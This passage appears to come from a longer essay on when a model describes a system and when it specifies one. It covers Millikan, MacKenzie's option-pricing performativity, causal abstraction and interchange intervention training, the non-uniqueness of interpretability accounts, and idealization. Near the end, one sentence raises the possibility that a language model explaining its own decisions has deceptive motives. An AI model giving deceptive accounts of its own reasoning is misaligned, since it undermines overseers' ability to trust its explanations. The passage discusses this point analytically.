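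Public language provides further examples. A parent who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" describes a custom and tells the child to follow it. When the chair of a meeting says "The meeting is adjourned" at the proper time, the meeting is officially over, even if the members keep debating motions. But the announcement also directs people to stop and leads them to expect that everyone else will, and it fails in these respects if the debate continues.

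The chair can therefore make part of the announcement true by saying it, but only because the members recognise the chair's authority. Millikan contrasts this with a resident who puts up a sign saying that a road is legally closed. If the resident has no right to close the road, the sign is false, no matter how many drivers turn back.

Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that adding Millikan's category to the core of theories like hers, which explain content by biological function, makes every representation pushmi-pullyu. That would remove the contrast with pure beliefs and desires that made the category interesting. The objection is serious for Millikan's theory of content but less so for the observation about the hen, because the chicks can respond to the call without inference whichever theory of content is correct.

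Ward (2026) sets a stricter standard for directive representations, requiring that a directive state help a system reach an outcome under varying conditions and that its contribution be separable from any particular behaviour. A person's intention to reach the station qualifies because it can lead her to walk, take a bus or change her route. A signal that triggers only one fixed response would not qualify. Whether the hen's call does would depend on how flexibly the chicks respond to it.

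### MacKenzie's option-pricing models

A model can also change its target without anyone giving it authority. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied such a case, involving options, in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), a history of financial models and their use in markets. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price.

In 1973, Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a theory of what an option should cost. For the right to buy a share that pays no dividend at a price K on a date T years away, the formula is

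C = S N(d₁) − K e^(−rT) N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here C is the price of the option, S is the current price of the share, r is the interest rate and N is the cumulative normal distribution. The share's volatility, σ, measures how much its price fluctuates. With a share price of 100, a fixed price of 100, one year to run and no interest, the option costs about 7.97 if the volatility is 20 per cent and about 11.92 if it is 30 per cent.

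Traders can look up every quantity in the formula except the volatility, but they can work backwards from an option's market price to the volatility that would produce it. This gives a simple test of the model, because options on the same share with the same expiry date should all imply the same volatility, whatever their fixed price.

The Chicago Board Options Exchange also opened in 1973, and its early prices did not match the model well. Black sold sheets of theoretical prices, which traders carried onto the floor and used to buy options that were cheap by the formula and sell those that were expensive. This trading tended to push prices towards the model, and by the mid-1980s the fit was close.

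MacKenzie calls this effect Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes. It occurs when the use of a model makes the world more like the model. It is difficult to establish how much of the improvement came from traders' use of the formula, because the market was also changing in other ways. For instance, the model assumes that trading is free, and trading became cheaper over the same period, so some of the model's assumptions would have become more accurate even if no trader had used it.

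The fit worsened after the stock market crash of October 1987. Options that protected their holders against a large fall became more expensive than the model predicted, so different options on the same stock index implied different volatilities, and this pattern persisted. MacKenzie considers whether the use of option theory contributed to the worse fit, an effect he calls counterperformativity.

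The possible link is portfolio insurance, a strategy derived from option theory. Funds that used it sold shares or futures as the market fell, to limit their losses. The theory assumed that these sales would not affect prices, but when many funds sold at once, they could push prices down further. Economists dispute how much this contributed to the crash. If it contributed substantially, people who relied on the model helped cause an event that made later prices fit the model less well.

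None of this made the formula a specification of the market. Although traders called options "mispriced", as if the market had broken a rule, a trader who bet on a correction that never came lost money and could not make the market comply. After 1987, traders put different volatilities into the formula for different options so that its results matched market prices. If an exchange had required its members to trade at the formula's prices, the formula would have been a specification, and a member who charged more would have broken the rules.

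The close match between prices and the formula in the mid-1980s is good evidence of how options were trading then, but poor evidence that the formula had described the market before traders began to use it. The early prices in Chicago are better evidence on that question, and they did not fit the formula well.

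## One equation used to test a network and to train it

Because researchers can change every weight in a neural network, they can measure how far it departs from an explanation of it, and then use the same measurement to train the network to match the explanation. Traders who relied on the option-pricing formula may have pushed prices towards it, but they could not correct prices directly. The measurement used for networks comes from a theory called causal abstraction.

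### Causal abstraction

It is often easy to write a short algorithm for a task in terms people understand. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when such an algorithm faithfully describes a network that performs the task, rather than being merely plausible.

They treat the algorithm and the network as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. In a network, the variables are the activations and the rules are the weighted sums. Intervening on a variable means ignoring its rule and setting its value by hand. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects.

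One example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The correct output is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. If both pairs match and a researcher changes the first pair's result to "no match", the algorithm outputs "false". A network that works the same way should also output "false" when the researcher makes the corresponding change to its activations.

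The researcher then has to decide which numbers to write into the network, since "no match" is a value in the algorithm and not a list of activations. An interchange intervention avoids the problem by copying the numbers from another run of the same network. It uses two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the network on the source and record the activations that correspond to the chosen variable.
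2. Run the network on the base, but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones.
3. Read the output.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that, for neural networks, it may be more natural to consider only values that the model produces. Arbitrary values could put the network into a state with no counterpart in the algorithm.

Write IntInv(M, b, s, V) for the output of a model M on the base b when the variable V has the value it takes on the source s. Let H be the account, L the network, and Π(V) the activations that correspond to V. The rule κ converts the network's raw output into an answer, for instance by picking the label with the highest score. For one variable at a time, H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every b and s,

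IntInv(H, b, s, V) = κ(IntInv(L, b, s, Π(V)))

Turner's equation for electronic circuits has the same form.

Large networks rarely satisfy this condition for every pair of inputs. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, therefore measure partial success by the share of pairs that satisfy it, which they call interchange intervention accuracy:

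IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[IntInv(H, b, s, V) = κ(IntInv(L, b, s, Π(V)))]

Here n is the number of possible inputs, and 1[…] equals one if the two sides agree and zero if they don't. Most tasks have too many pairs to try them all, so researchers draw a random sample. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the test only checks whether the network and the account give the same output for that input.

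### A network that computes AND

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the measure with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are 1 for true and 0 for false, and two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The output is true if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |
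| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.5 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.45 | false |
| true, true | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |

The network computes AND correctly on all four pairs of inputs. A natural account of it has one variable for the first input, another for the second, and an output that is true if both are true. Hidden unit 1 depends mostly on the first input and hidden unit 2 mostly on the second, so they are the obvious counterparts of the two variables.

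Now suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and we swap unit 1. In the account, the first variable becomes true and the second is already true, so the output should be true. In the network, unit 1 takes 0.45 from the source and unit 2 keeps 0.5 from the base. The sum is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so the output is false.

The four inputs form 16 ordered pairs of base and source, so the two units allow 32 interchanges. Swapping unit 1 produces two more failures. With the base (false, true) and the source (true, true), the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1, and with the base (true, true) and the source (true, false), it is 0.45 + 0.55 − 1. Both sums are exactly zero, so neither is above zero. Unit 2 fails on three interchanges in the same way, so the account and the network agree on 26 of 32, or 81.25 per cent.

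That score is less impressive than it sounds. According to the account, only 8 of the 32 interchanges should give true, so a network that always output false would score 75 per cent. The actual network outputs true in two of those 8, and in both cases the swap had no effect because the base and the source were both (true, true). To judge an interchange accuracy, one needs to know what a network that ignores its input would score on the same pairs.

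The failures never appear in ordinary use, because no single input gives unit 1 the value 0.45 and unit 2 the value 0.5. They show that the network relies on the two small weights of 0.05, which the account leaves out. When both inputs are true, these weights contribute 0.1 to a total that exceeds the threshold by only 0.05.

### Changing the account or changing the network

A researcher who uses the account as a description has to revise it, for example into a weighted sum with a threshold. Unit 1 contributes 45 points if the first input is true and 5 if the second is, unit 2 contributes 5 points for the first and 50 for the second, and the output is true if the total is above 100. This account agrees with the network on all 32 interchanges, but it is just the network with its numbers multiplied by 100, so it is more accurate but no longer simplifies the network.

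A shorter revision also passes the test. In it, each unit computes AND on its own, and the output is true if both units are true. In the network, a swap produces true only when the base and the source are both (true, true), as this revision predicts. More than one account can therefore pass the test.

Someone who wants a network with one variable for each input will keep the original account and change the weights instead. Geiger and colleagues do this by turning the comparison into a loss. With C for the account and N_θ for a network with weights θ, the loss is

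Σ_b Σ_s Loss(IntInv(C, b, s, V), IntInv(N_θ, b, s, Π(V)))

The training formula has the same two terms as the accuracy formula and differs only in replacing the yes-or-no comparison with a graded penalty, so that the training procedure can compute which way to move each weight. Geiger and colleagues call the method interchange intervention training. Training uses the account's output as the correct label for what the network should do after a swap.

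For the AND network, they apply a single update, using the failed interchange above. The account requires true and the network computes −0.05. The weights they publish match a logistic loss with a step size of 0.1. That loss converts −0.05 into a probability of 0.4875 for true, which is 0.5125 too low. Each weight therefore rises by about 0.051 times the number it multiplied in the run. Unit 1 got its value from the source, where the first input was 1, so its weight on the first input rises from 0.45 to 0.5012. Its weight on the second input multiplied zero and stays at 0.05. The updated network is

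h₁ = 0.5012x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5512x₂

and its output is true if 1.0231h₁ + 1.0256h₂ − 0.9488 is above zero. The same swap now gives about 0.129, so the output is true. The ordinary outputs have not changed, and all 32 interchanges agree with the account.

The small weights of 0.05 are still there, and unit 1 still has a slightly higher value when the second input is true. The account omits this difference but now fits the network, because training stopped the difference from affecting any output.

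### What zero loss guarantees

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero, the account is a causal abstraction of the network. The proof requires that the loss for each pair is never negative, and is zero only if the network's answer matches the account's. The total loss is the sum of these terms, so it can be zero only if every term is zero. The network and the account must then agree on every pair, which is the definition of abstraction.

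The reverse does not hold, as the AND network shows. After the update, the account fits perfectly, but the logistic loss on the worked example has fallen only from about 0.72 to 0.63, because the network gives "true" a probability of 53 per cent.

The guarantee describes a limit that training approaches but does not reach. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) observes that cross-entropy (the usual loss for choosing between labels, of which the logistic loss is the two-label version) reaches zero only when the output gives the required label with certainty. Training also uses only a sample of pairs. Researchers therefore have to measure interchange accuracy after training, since they cannot infer it from the proof. The guarantee also covers only the activations that correspond to a variable in the account. *InterpBench* (2024) narrows this gap with a stricter version that intervenes on the remaining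 activations too.

### The experiments of 2022

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, using networks that were small or a few years old. They compared it with ordinary training and with two other ways of using the same account. In multi-task training, researchers train small classifiers to read the account's variables from the corresponding activations, and also use the classifiers' errors to update the network's weights. In data augmentation, they recombine parts of the inputs and use the account to label the new inputs.

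In the first task, MNIST-PVR, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits. The top left digit is a pointer. The answer is the top right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom right digit otherwise. The account has one variable for each of the four digits and a rule for following the pointer. The training set left out every grid with a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right corner, and left out other digits from the two bottom corners, so the test required combinations of digit and position that were absent from training. The network was ResNet18, a standard image classifier.

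| Training method | Correct answers on the test (%) | Interchange accuracy on the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 0.00 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 90.90 | 92.00 |
| Interchange, same position only | 0.09 | 16.88 |
| Interchange, across positions | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| Interchange, across positions, with multi-task | 96.01 | 96.64 |

Interchange training did far better than ordinary training, but only when it included swaps across positions, such as copying the activations for a 1 in the top left corner into the part of the network that handles the top right. These swaps expose the network to something close to the missing combinations during training. Data augmentation, a simpler use of the same account, does this with the images themselves, which is probably why it comes within about three percentage points of interchange training.

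Geiger and colleagues imposed the four variables on the network, but its architecture limited where they could put them. In early trials, they found that each digit variable had to correspond to the quadrant of the layer directly above its image, and that layers closer to the output did not work.

In the second task, ReaSCAN, the network receives a map of a grid and a command, such as to walk to a yellow square, and has to output the right sequence of actions. The account has four steps: working out the target's size, colour and shape from the command, finding the target on the map, computing the horizontal and vertical distances to it, and producing the actions. Geiger and colleagues assigned blocks of activations to these variables. For example, one half of a list of 100 activations had to hold the vertical distance and the other half the horizontal distance.

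They tested the network on four kinds of cases that were not in the training data: yellow squares, small cylinders, targets to the south-west, and routes of more than ten actions. The table gives the percentage of action sequences that were exactly right, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | New colour | New size | New direction | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.98 | 41.67 | 0.00 | 5.72 |
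| Multi-task | 76.91 | 39.46 | 0.00 | 9.05 |
| Interchange | 74.12 | 65.65 | 0.26 | 10.20 |
| Interchange with multi-task | 80.37 | 74.84 | 14.72 | 25.82 |

Interchange training alone did much better than ordinary training on new colours and sizes, although multi-task training did about as well on new colours. Even the combined method failed on most of the new directions and lengths. Its interchange accuracy was 75.34 per cent on new sizes, but only 11.79 per cent on new directions and 8.49 per cent on new lengths. A network can therefore learn to follow an account on familiar cases but largely stop following it on unfamiliar ones.

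The third task, MQNLI, is to determine whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The account first computes the relation between the two verb phrases, here that happily eating some stale bread entails eating some bread, and then uses this relation to compare the whole sentences.

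This account began as a description. An earlier study had trained BERT, a language model with 12 layers, on the task. BERT reached about 90 per cent accuracy, and interchange interventions showed that it represented the relation between phrases only partially. Geiger and colleagues then correctly predicted that BERT would solve the task if they taught it to represent the relation fully. When they placed the variable in the sixth layer or later, both accuracy and interchange accuracy came close to 100 per cent. Accuracy was lower when they placed it in earlier layers.

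The network trained with data augmentation also produced perfect labels on this task, but its interchange accuracy was very low, so the account described only the network trained with the other method.

### Predicting blood glucose

Other researchers have since used the method for different purposes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) cites studies that used it to train a smaller language model to copy a larger one, and to teach models that read whole words or word pieces about individual letters. *Introducing Expertise Logic into Graph Representation Learning from A Causal Perspective* (2023) uses interchanges to teach expert rules to a network that processes graphs, because the training data may not include every case the rules cover. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a small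 transformer trained for 70 hours with the stricter version of the method to complete names using a known circuit.

Esponera and Cinà wanted to predict blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. The account they used was a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for preclinical trials of insulin treatments. It tracks 13 quantities, such as glucose in the stomach and insulin in the liver. They gave the network one module for each quantity and connected the modules in the same way the simulator connects the quantities.

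The simulator describes patients and specifies the network. Its developers treat it as a description, since they revised the 2008 version after its predictions of low blood sugar failed to match clinical trials. Esponera and Cinà used the 2008 version because its code is open. They compressed its many small time steps into one, which left two loops in the equations, and then deleted terms to remove the loops. They removed the loops to suit the method, not because patients lack feedback between these quantities. They report that this makes the simulator less realistic, but that the resulting errors stay within clinically safe limits.

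The network trained on 200 virtual patients, including 40 for validation, and predicted glucose at four times after breakfast for 30 others. Across ten runs, interchange training reduced the average error at all four times, from 12.9 to 12.0 mg/dL at 30 minutes and from 19.4 to 19.0 at 120 minutes. These gains are smaller than the variation between runs, and Esponera and Cinà did not test them for statistical significance. With the loops restored, the results were mixed. One version of the network had a higher squared error at 60 minutes with interchange training (1,284) than without it (977).

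All the test patients were simulated, so the experiment shows how closely a network can match a simulator. Any mistake in the simulator would count as correct behaviour. Esponera and Cinà warn that interchange training will align a network with a flawed causal model just as it does with a sound one.

They could also calculate the loss for each module separately. At 60 minutes, it was slightly higher for the two modules that represent glucose in plasma and tissue (2.40 and 2.35, against about 2.2 for most others), where the simulator's equations are most complex. These differences are small compared with the spread within each module. Still, developers could use such a breakdown to find which part of a specification a network has failed to meet.

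### Keeping the network fixed

The same loss can train the explanation instead of the network. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) starts with a trained classifier, for example one that labels internet memes as offensive or harmless, and freezes its weights. It then trains a second system to explain the classifier. This system includes a copy of the classifier's final layers, and its loss penalises any difference between the outputs of the copy and the original after matching interchanges. When the two disagree, training changes the explainer and not the classifier, so the explainer is a description of the classifier.

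However, the reader of an explanation doesn't see the copy or its outputs. The explainer's language model learned to write the text from explanations that people wrote for the same kinds of example. Agreement between the copy and the classifier is therefore only indirect evidence that the text describes the classifier accurately.

Researchers can also keep the account and the network fixed and train the correspondence between them. Distributed alignment search looks for one or more directions in the activations where a swap has the effect that the account predicts. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) and *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) use related methods on language models with frozen weights. But *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that an intervention trained to produce an output can itself create that output. A successful swap may then be better evidence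 about the search than about how the network normally works.

But training the correspondence does not always produce agreement. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model that adds numbers stores the digit it carries from one column to the next. A search over 1,024 pairs of problems looked for where in the activations the carried digit might be. On 64 new pairs, swapping that part of the activations produced the predicted answer for one pair in one version of the model and eight in another. This is strong evidence that the digit is not stored where the search located it, though the model might still store it in a form that the method cannot detect.

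When an account fits a network only partly, researchers can also revise the account. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) combines several simple accounts and uses interchange accuracy to measure whether the combination is more faithful. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses the same measure to compare algorithms that might explain how Qwen3-1.7B, a pretrained language model, makes its predictions.

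*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) says that in this kind of work a researcher supplies the causal model, which is then "tested or imposed". The equation is the same in both cases, so a team that publishes a high interchange accuracy should also report what it allowed to change: the weights, the causal model or the correspondence between them.

### What the account explains after training

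Before its update, the AND network already gave the four outputs that the account predicts. But the account did not explain how the network produced them, because it wrongly predicted what would happen if one unit had a different value. After the update, the account correctly predicts the result of every interchange. Geiger and colleagues argue that the higher the interchange accuracy, the more justified people are in reasoning about the account instead of the network, and at 100 per cent a developer can use the AND model to predict the result of any of the 32 swaps.

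This is a real gain, but it concerns the updated network. The weighted sum is still the better account of the original.

The account also gives a new kind of explanation, because the network was trained to match it. The top right quadrant of the trained ResNet18 holds the identity of the top right digit partly because training penalised any other arrangement. In the same way, a floor plan explains why a house has a door where it does.

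For this reason, the lower score can be better evidence of what networks learn unaided. After ordinary training, ResNet18 had an interchange accuracy of 88.80 per cent on the training grids, although it had not been trained to follow the account. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, which keeps information from neighbouring parts of an image together. Interchange training raised the figure to 99.00 per cent, but much of that agreement reflects the account they imposed.

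Even successful training leaves some questions open. The account of the digit task assumes that the network can recognise handwriting and does not explain how. The account also always gives the right answer, so it cannot explain the network's mistakes. In ReaSCAN, the best network got about 26 per cent of the longer routes right. To explain the errors on the rest, a researcher has to study the network again and write an account in which those errors can occur.

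## How far a simplified account can be trusted as a description

Two different accounts of the small AND network passed every interchange, so the test could not show which was the better description. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense, that is, whether only one explanation will pass if researchers settle in advance which behaviour they want to explain and what counts as passing.

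### Counting the accounts that pass

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. They looked for accounts made of logic gates, using both of the main strategies in interpretability research.

In the strategy they call "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. Wang and colleagues studied name completion in this way. The error of a circuit S, compared with the full network g on a set of inputs X, is

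1 − (1/|X|) Σ_x 1[S(x) = g(x)]

which is zero if the two always give the same output. In the XOR network, 85 circuits had zero error. Each of them also had many interpretations, 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in total.

A single unit can have several interpretations, depending on which activations a researcher counts as true. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. The unit matches an OR gate on all four input combinations if activations above 0.2 count as true, and it matches an AND gate equally well if the threshold is 0.6.

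The other strategy, "what-then-where", starts with a candidate algorithm and uses interchange interventions to search for it in the activations. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 ways to compute XOR that could fit in a network of this depth. They tested only two and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm, so the test did not show which algorithm the network used or where it was implemented.

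In further networks trained on various logic gates, the number of valid accounts rose quickly as the hidden layers widened from two units to five. Among networks with at least one valid account, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one alignment. The true numbers are higher, because the search skipped the densest circuits.

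Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer valid accounts, at least up to four gates, perhaps because having more to do left less spare capacity for alternatives. The problem also appears in a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. It may be milder in large language models, whose circuits nobody can enumerate, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects it to disappear has to explain why. Choosing the simplest account does not solve the problem, since in their experiments this did not narrow the accounts to one.

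### Maps that do the network's work

Researchers looking for an algorithm in a network also have to choose what kinds of map between the two to allow. Distributed alignment search trains the map but normally allows only rotations of the activations, so that each variable in the account corresponds to a set of directions. This restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly, and the evidence for that is mixed. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the restriction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when it is removed.

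Let φ be a reversible map that turns a layer's activations into another list of the same length. A researcher applies φ to the activations from the base and the source, copies some entries from the source's list into the base's, and uses the inverse of φ to turn the mixed list back into activations:

h′ = φ⁻¹(mix(φ(h_base), φ(h_source)))

Sutter and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm and any network, some φ gives perfect interchange accuracy. They make five assumptions:

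- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the proof works because the mixed list can carry enough information to identify the two inputs that produced it. The inverse map can then act as a lookup table that returns, for each pair of inputs, activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. The agreement is perfect, but the inverse map performs the computation that the account attributes to the network.

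The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. The task was to decide whether two pairs both match or both differ. With a linear map, interchange accuracy fell substantially in the third layer of a trained network, which might suggest where the network stores the two comparisons. With a non-linear map, the fall disappeared. The most complex maps scored over 80 per cent even on a network with random weights. For one algorithm, which copies the first input, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, and further tests suggested that the non-linear maps were too small for it.

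Sutter and colleagues found more extreme results for name completion. They tested the Pythia family of language models against an account with a single variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order or the reverse. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on untrained models. A perfect score with an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence that a network uses the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

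Linear maps did better in this respect. As the largest model Sutter and colleagues used, with 410 million parameters, learned the task, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance. This suggests that the score reflected something about the model, but they say they cannot formalize this intuition. The score was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

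Interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data, which exposed some of the overfitting. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that a system implements a computation if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system, but that researchers should study implementation together with generalisation and prediction. By that standard, a map that fails on new names is poor support for an account of how a network handles names.

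### One explanation or several

Even if several accounts pass the available tests, one of them may still be right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network that generalises already contains an explanation of its behaviour, namely the computations it performs on its learned representations. They call this the ur-explanation and regard it as unique. A researcher's account is faithful to the extent that it matches the network's activations at each layer, so an account that matches only the outputs may not be faithful at all.

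Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument for scientific realism. Satellite navigation relies on the theory of relativity, and it would be a miracle if a theory far from the truth made such accurate predictions. Similarly, they argue that networks would not succeed on new data unless their representations corresponded at least roughly to things in the world. By the same reasoning, they argue that an account of a network is probably close to the ur-explanation if it successfully predicts the activations at each layer and the effects of changing them.

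The argument gives better support for there being something to discover than for there being only one such thing. Incompatible accounts of the XOR network all had perfect interchange accuracy, so that measure cannot favour one of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that matching the activations at every layer is a stricter test, and it might well eliminate many of the 159 alignments. However, a list of every step of the network's arithmetic would always pass that test, and they do not count such a list as a good explanation. A shorter account has to treat some different activations as the same, and researchers have to choose which ones.

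Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this choice depends on what people want to do. Someone who wants to steer a network can tolerate more error than someone who wants to guarantee that it is safe. So even if the ur-explanation is unique, it may have no single best simplification. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also leave open whether people could understand the ur-explanation, because a network might use concepts that have no human equivalent.

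Méloux and colleagues suggest that an account may not need to be unique if it lets people predict or control the network. Classical mechanics provides a precedent, since its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Philosophers who welcome several explanations of one phenomenon often point out that the explanations serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. Neither difference explains the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues kept both the purpose and the method of simplification fixed.

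Some questions about networks do not require anyone to choose an account. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to find out whether two networks share an interpretation without saying what it is. They make variants of each network by altering components that do not affect the behaviour, and check whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. With two comparisons in each of n rounds, and s for the number of times the network's own variant is at least as close, the score is

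1 − |s/n − 1|

The score is 0 if the network's own variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they had written. These networks decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its members. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On name completion, it averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two, which matches earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

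A researcher who understood a small Pythia model could use a high score as evidence that the same account applies to a larger one. But the method relies on earlier studies' choice of circuit, because it starts from components they placed outside it, and on an assumption about encoding, because it measures similarity linearly. The other experiments give reason to doubt both the choice and the assumption.

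### Evidence of several kinds

Biologists rarely accept an account of a mechanism based on a single measurement. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by decomposing a behaviour into simpler functions, locating each function in a part of the network, and putting the parts back together to see whether they produce the behaviour. Marcin Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) recommends the same three activities.

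Kästner and Crook's main example is Chris Olah and colleagues' work on InceptionV1, an image classifier with a circuit for detecting curves. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters. The researchers first generated images that strongly activated particular units, and these images suggested that some units detect curves. Such images can be interpreted in many ways, so the researchers also recorded how the units responded to natural photographs. The units might still have been detecting a few specific curved objects, so the researchers tested them on artificial curves. The units responded whatever the colour of the curve and whether or not it was filled in, which is evidence against their detecting only specific objects.

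The researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of the circuit, and showed it the same images as they had shown InceptionV1. The two networks responded very similarly. The account was a specification for the new network and a description of InceptionV1. If the new network had implemented the account correctly but responded differently from InceptionV1, the researchers would have had to revise the account.

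Passing several unrelated tests is stronger evidence for an account than a high score on one, because a wrong account would have to pass them all. It still does not prove that no other account fits. A hand-built network shows that the mechanism in the account can produce the responses, but another mechanism might produce them too.

Kästner and Crook think an account can be useful without covering every parameter. They cite a weakness in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this, but researchers could easily explain it after finding units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Their account included the part of CLIP relevant to this error, though it left out most of the model.

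### Deliberate falsehoods

Accounts of networks often omit things and include statements that are strictly false. An idealization, as philosophers use the term, is a deliberate falsehood that makes a model simpler or more useful. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg distinguishes idealizations by their purpose. Galilean idealization makes a problem manageable, for example by treating a slope as frictionless, and scientists expect to correct it later. In minimalist idealization, scientists keep only the factors that make the main difference to a phenomenon and do not intend to add the rest. In multiple-models idealization, they keep several conflicting models because each is useful for something different, as weather forecasters do.

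Replacement models are close to the Galilean kind. They are simpler stand-ins for part of a network, which researchers study because the original is too difficult. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the MLPs of a language model with a stand-in made of sparse features. With the stand-in, the top prediction for the next token matched the original model's in only about half of cases. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add the stand-in's errors back as separate terms, which restores the original output exactly but leaves the errors unexplained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that substituting some accounts for part of a network's computation noticeably changes the network's performance.

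In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Angela Potochnik defends idealizations that nobody plans to correct. She argues that science aims at understanding more than at literal truth, and that a falsehood can help people see a causal pattern by removing distracting detail. One could defend the three-step account of name completion on these grounds, because it makes it easy to see why repetition usually leads to the right answer, even though GPT-2 small does not cleanly remove repeated names. The defence fails for sentences with two Marys and two Johns, where the account predicts no answer. People who rely on an idealization need to know where it stops working, and they cannot learn this from the idealization itself.

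Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends simplified explanations for people affected by automated decisions. He argues that an explanation can often sacrifice completeness and faithfulness to how a system works, in favour of intelligibility. For example, when a city council bans tall buildings, people want to know what the councillors believed and wanted. Scans of their brains would be more complete but less useful. In Zerilli's view, an explanation of an automated decision is often good enough if it has this familiar form, citing beliefs and desires, and predicts the system's behaviour well, even if it is highly idealized.

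Zerilli gives the example of a network that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. Suppose that, as far as anyone can tell, it rates people as high risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. We can then predict that it will give a low risk score to an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7 for seriousness. He also cites Dressel and Farid's finding that age and the number of previous convictions were enough to predict the scores of a real tool that used 137 variables.

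Predictive accuracy is a reasonable standard for many descriptions, but an accurate explanation can still omit what matters most about a decision. An explanation based on two variables could predict the tool's output for nearly every prisoner and still omit that the tool uses ethnic background in the few remaining cases. Zerilli says that reliance on someone's Hispanic heritage would be grounds for a legal challenge. He also assumes that the system cannot have deceptive motives, which is plausible for a risk classifier but would need a separate argument for a language model that explains its own decisions.

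### When a description becomes a requirement

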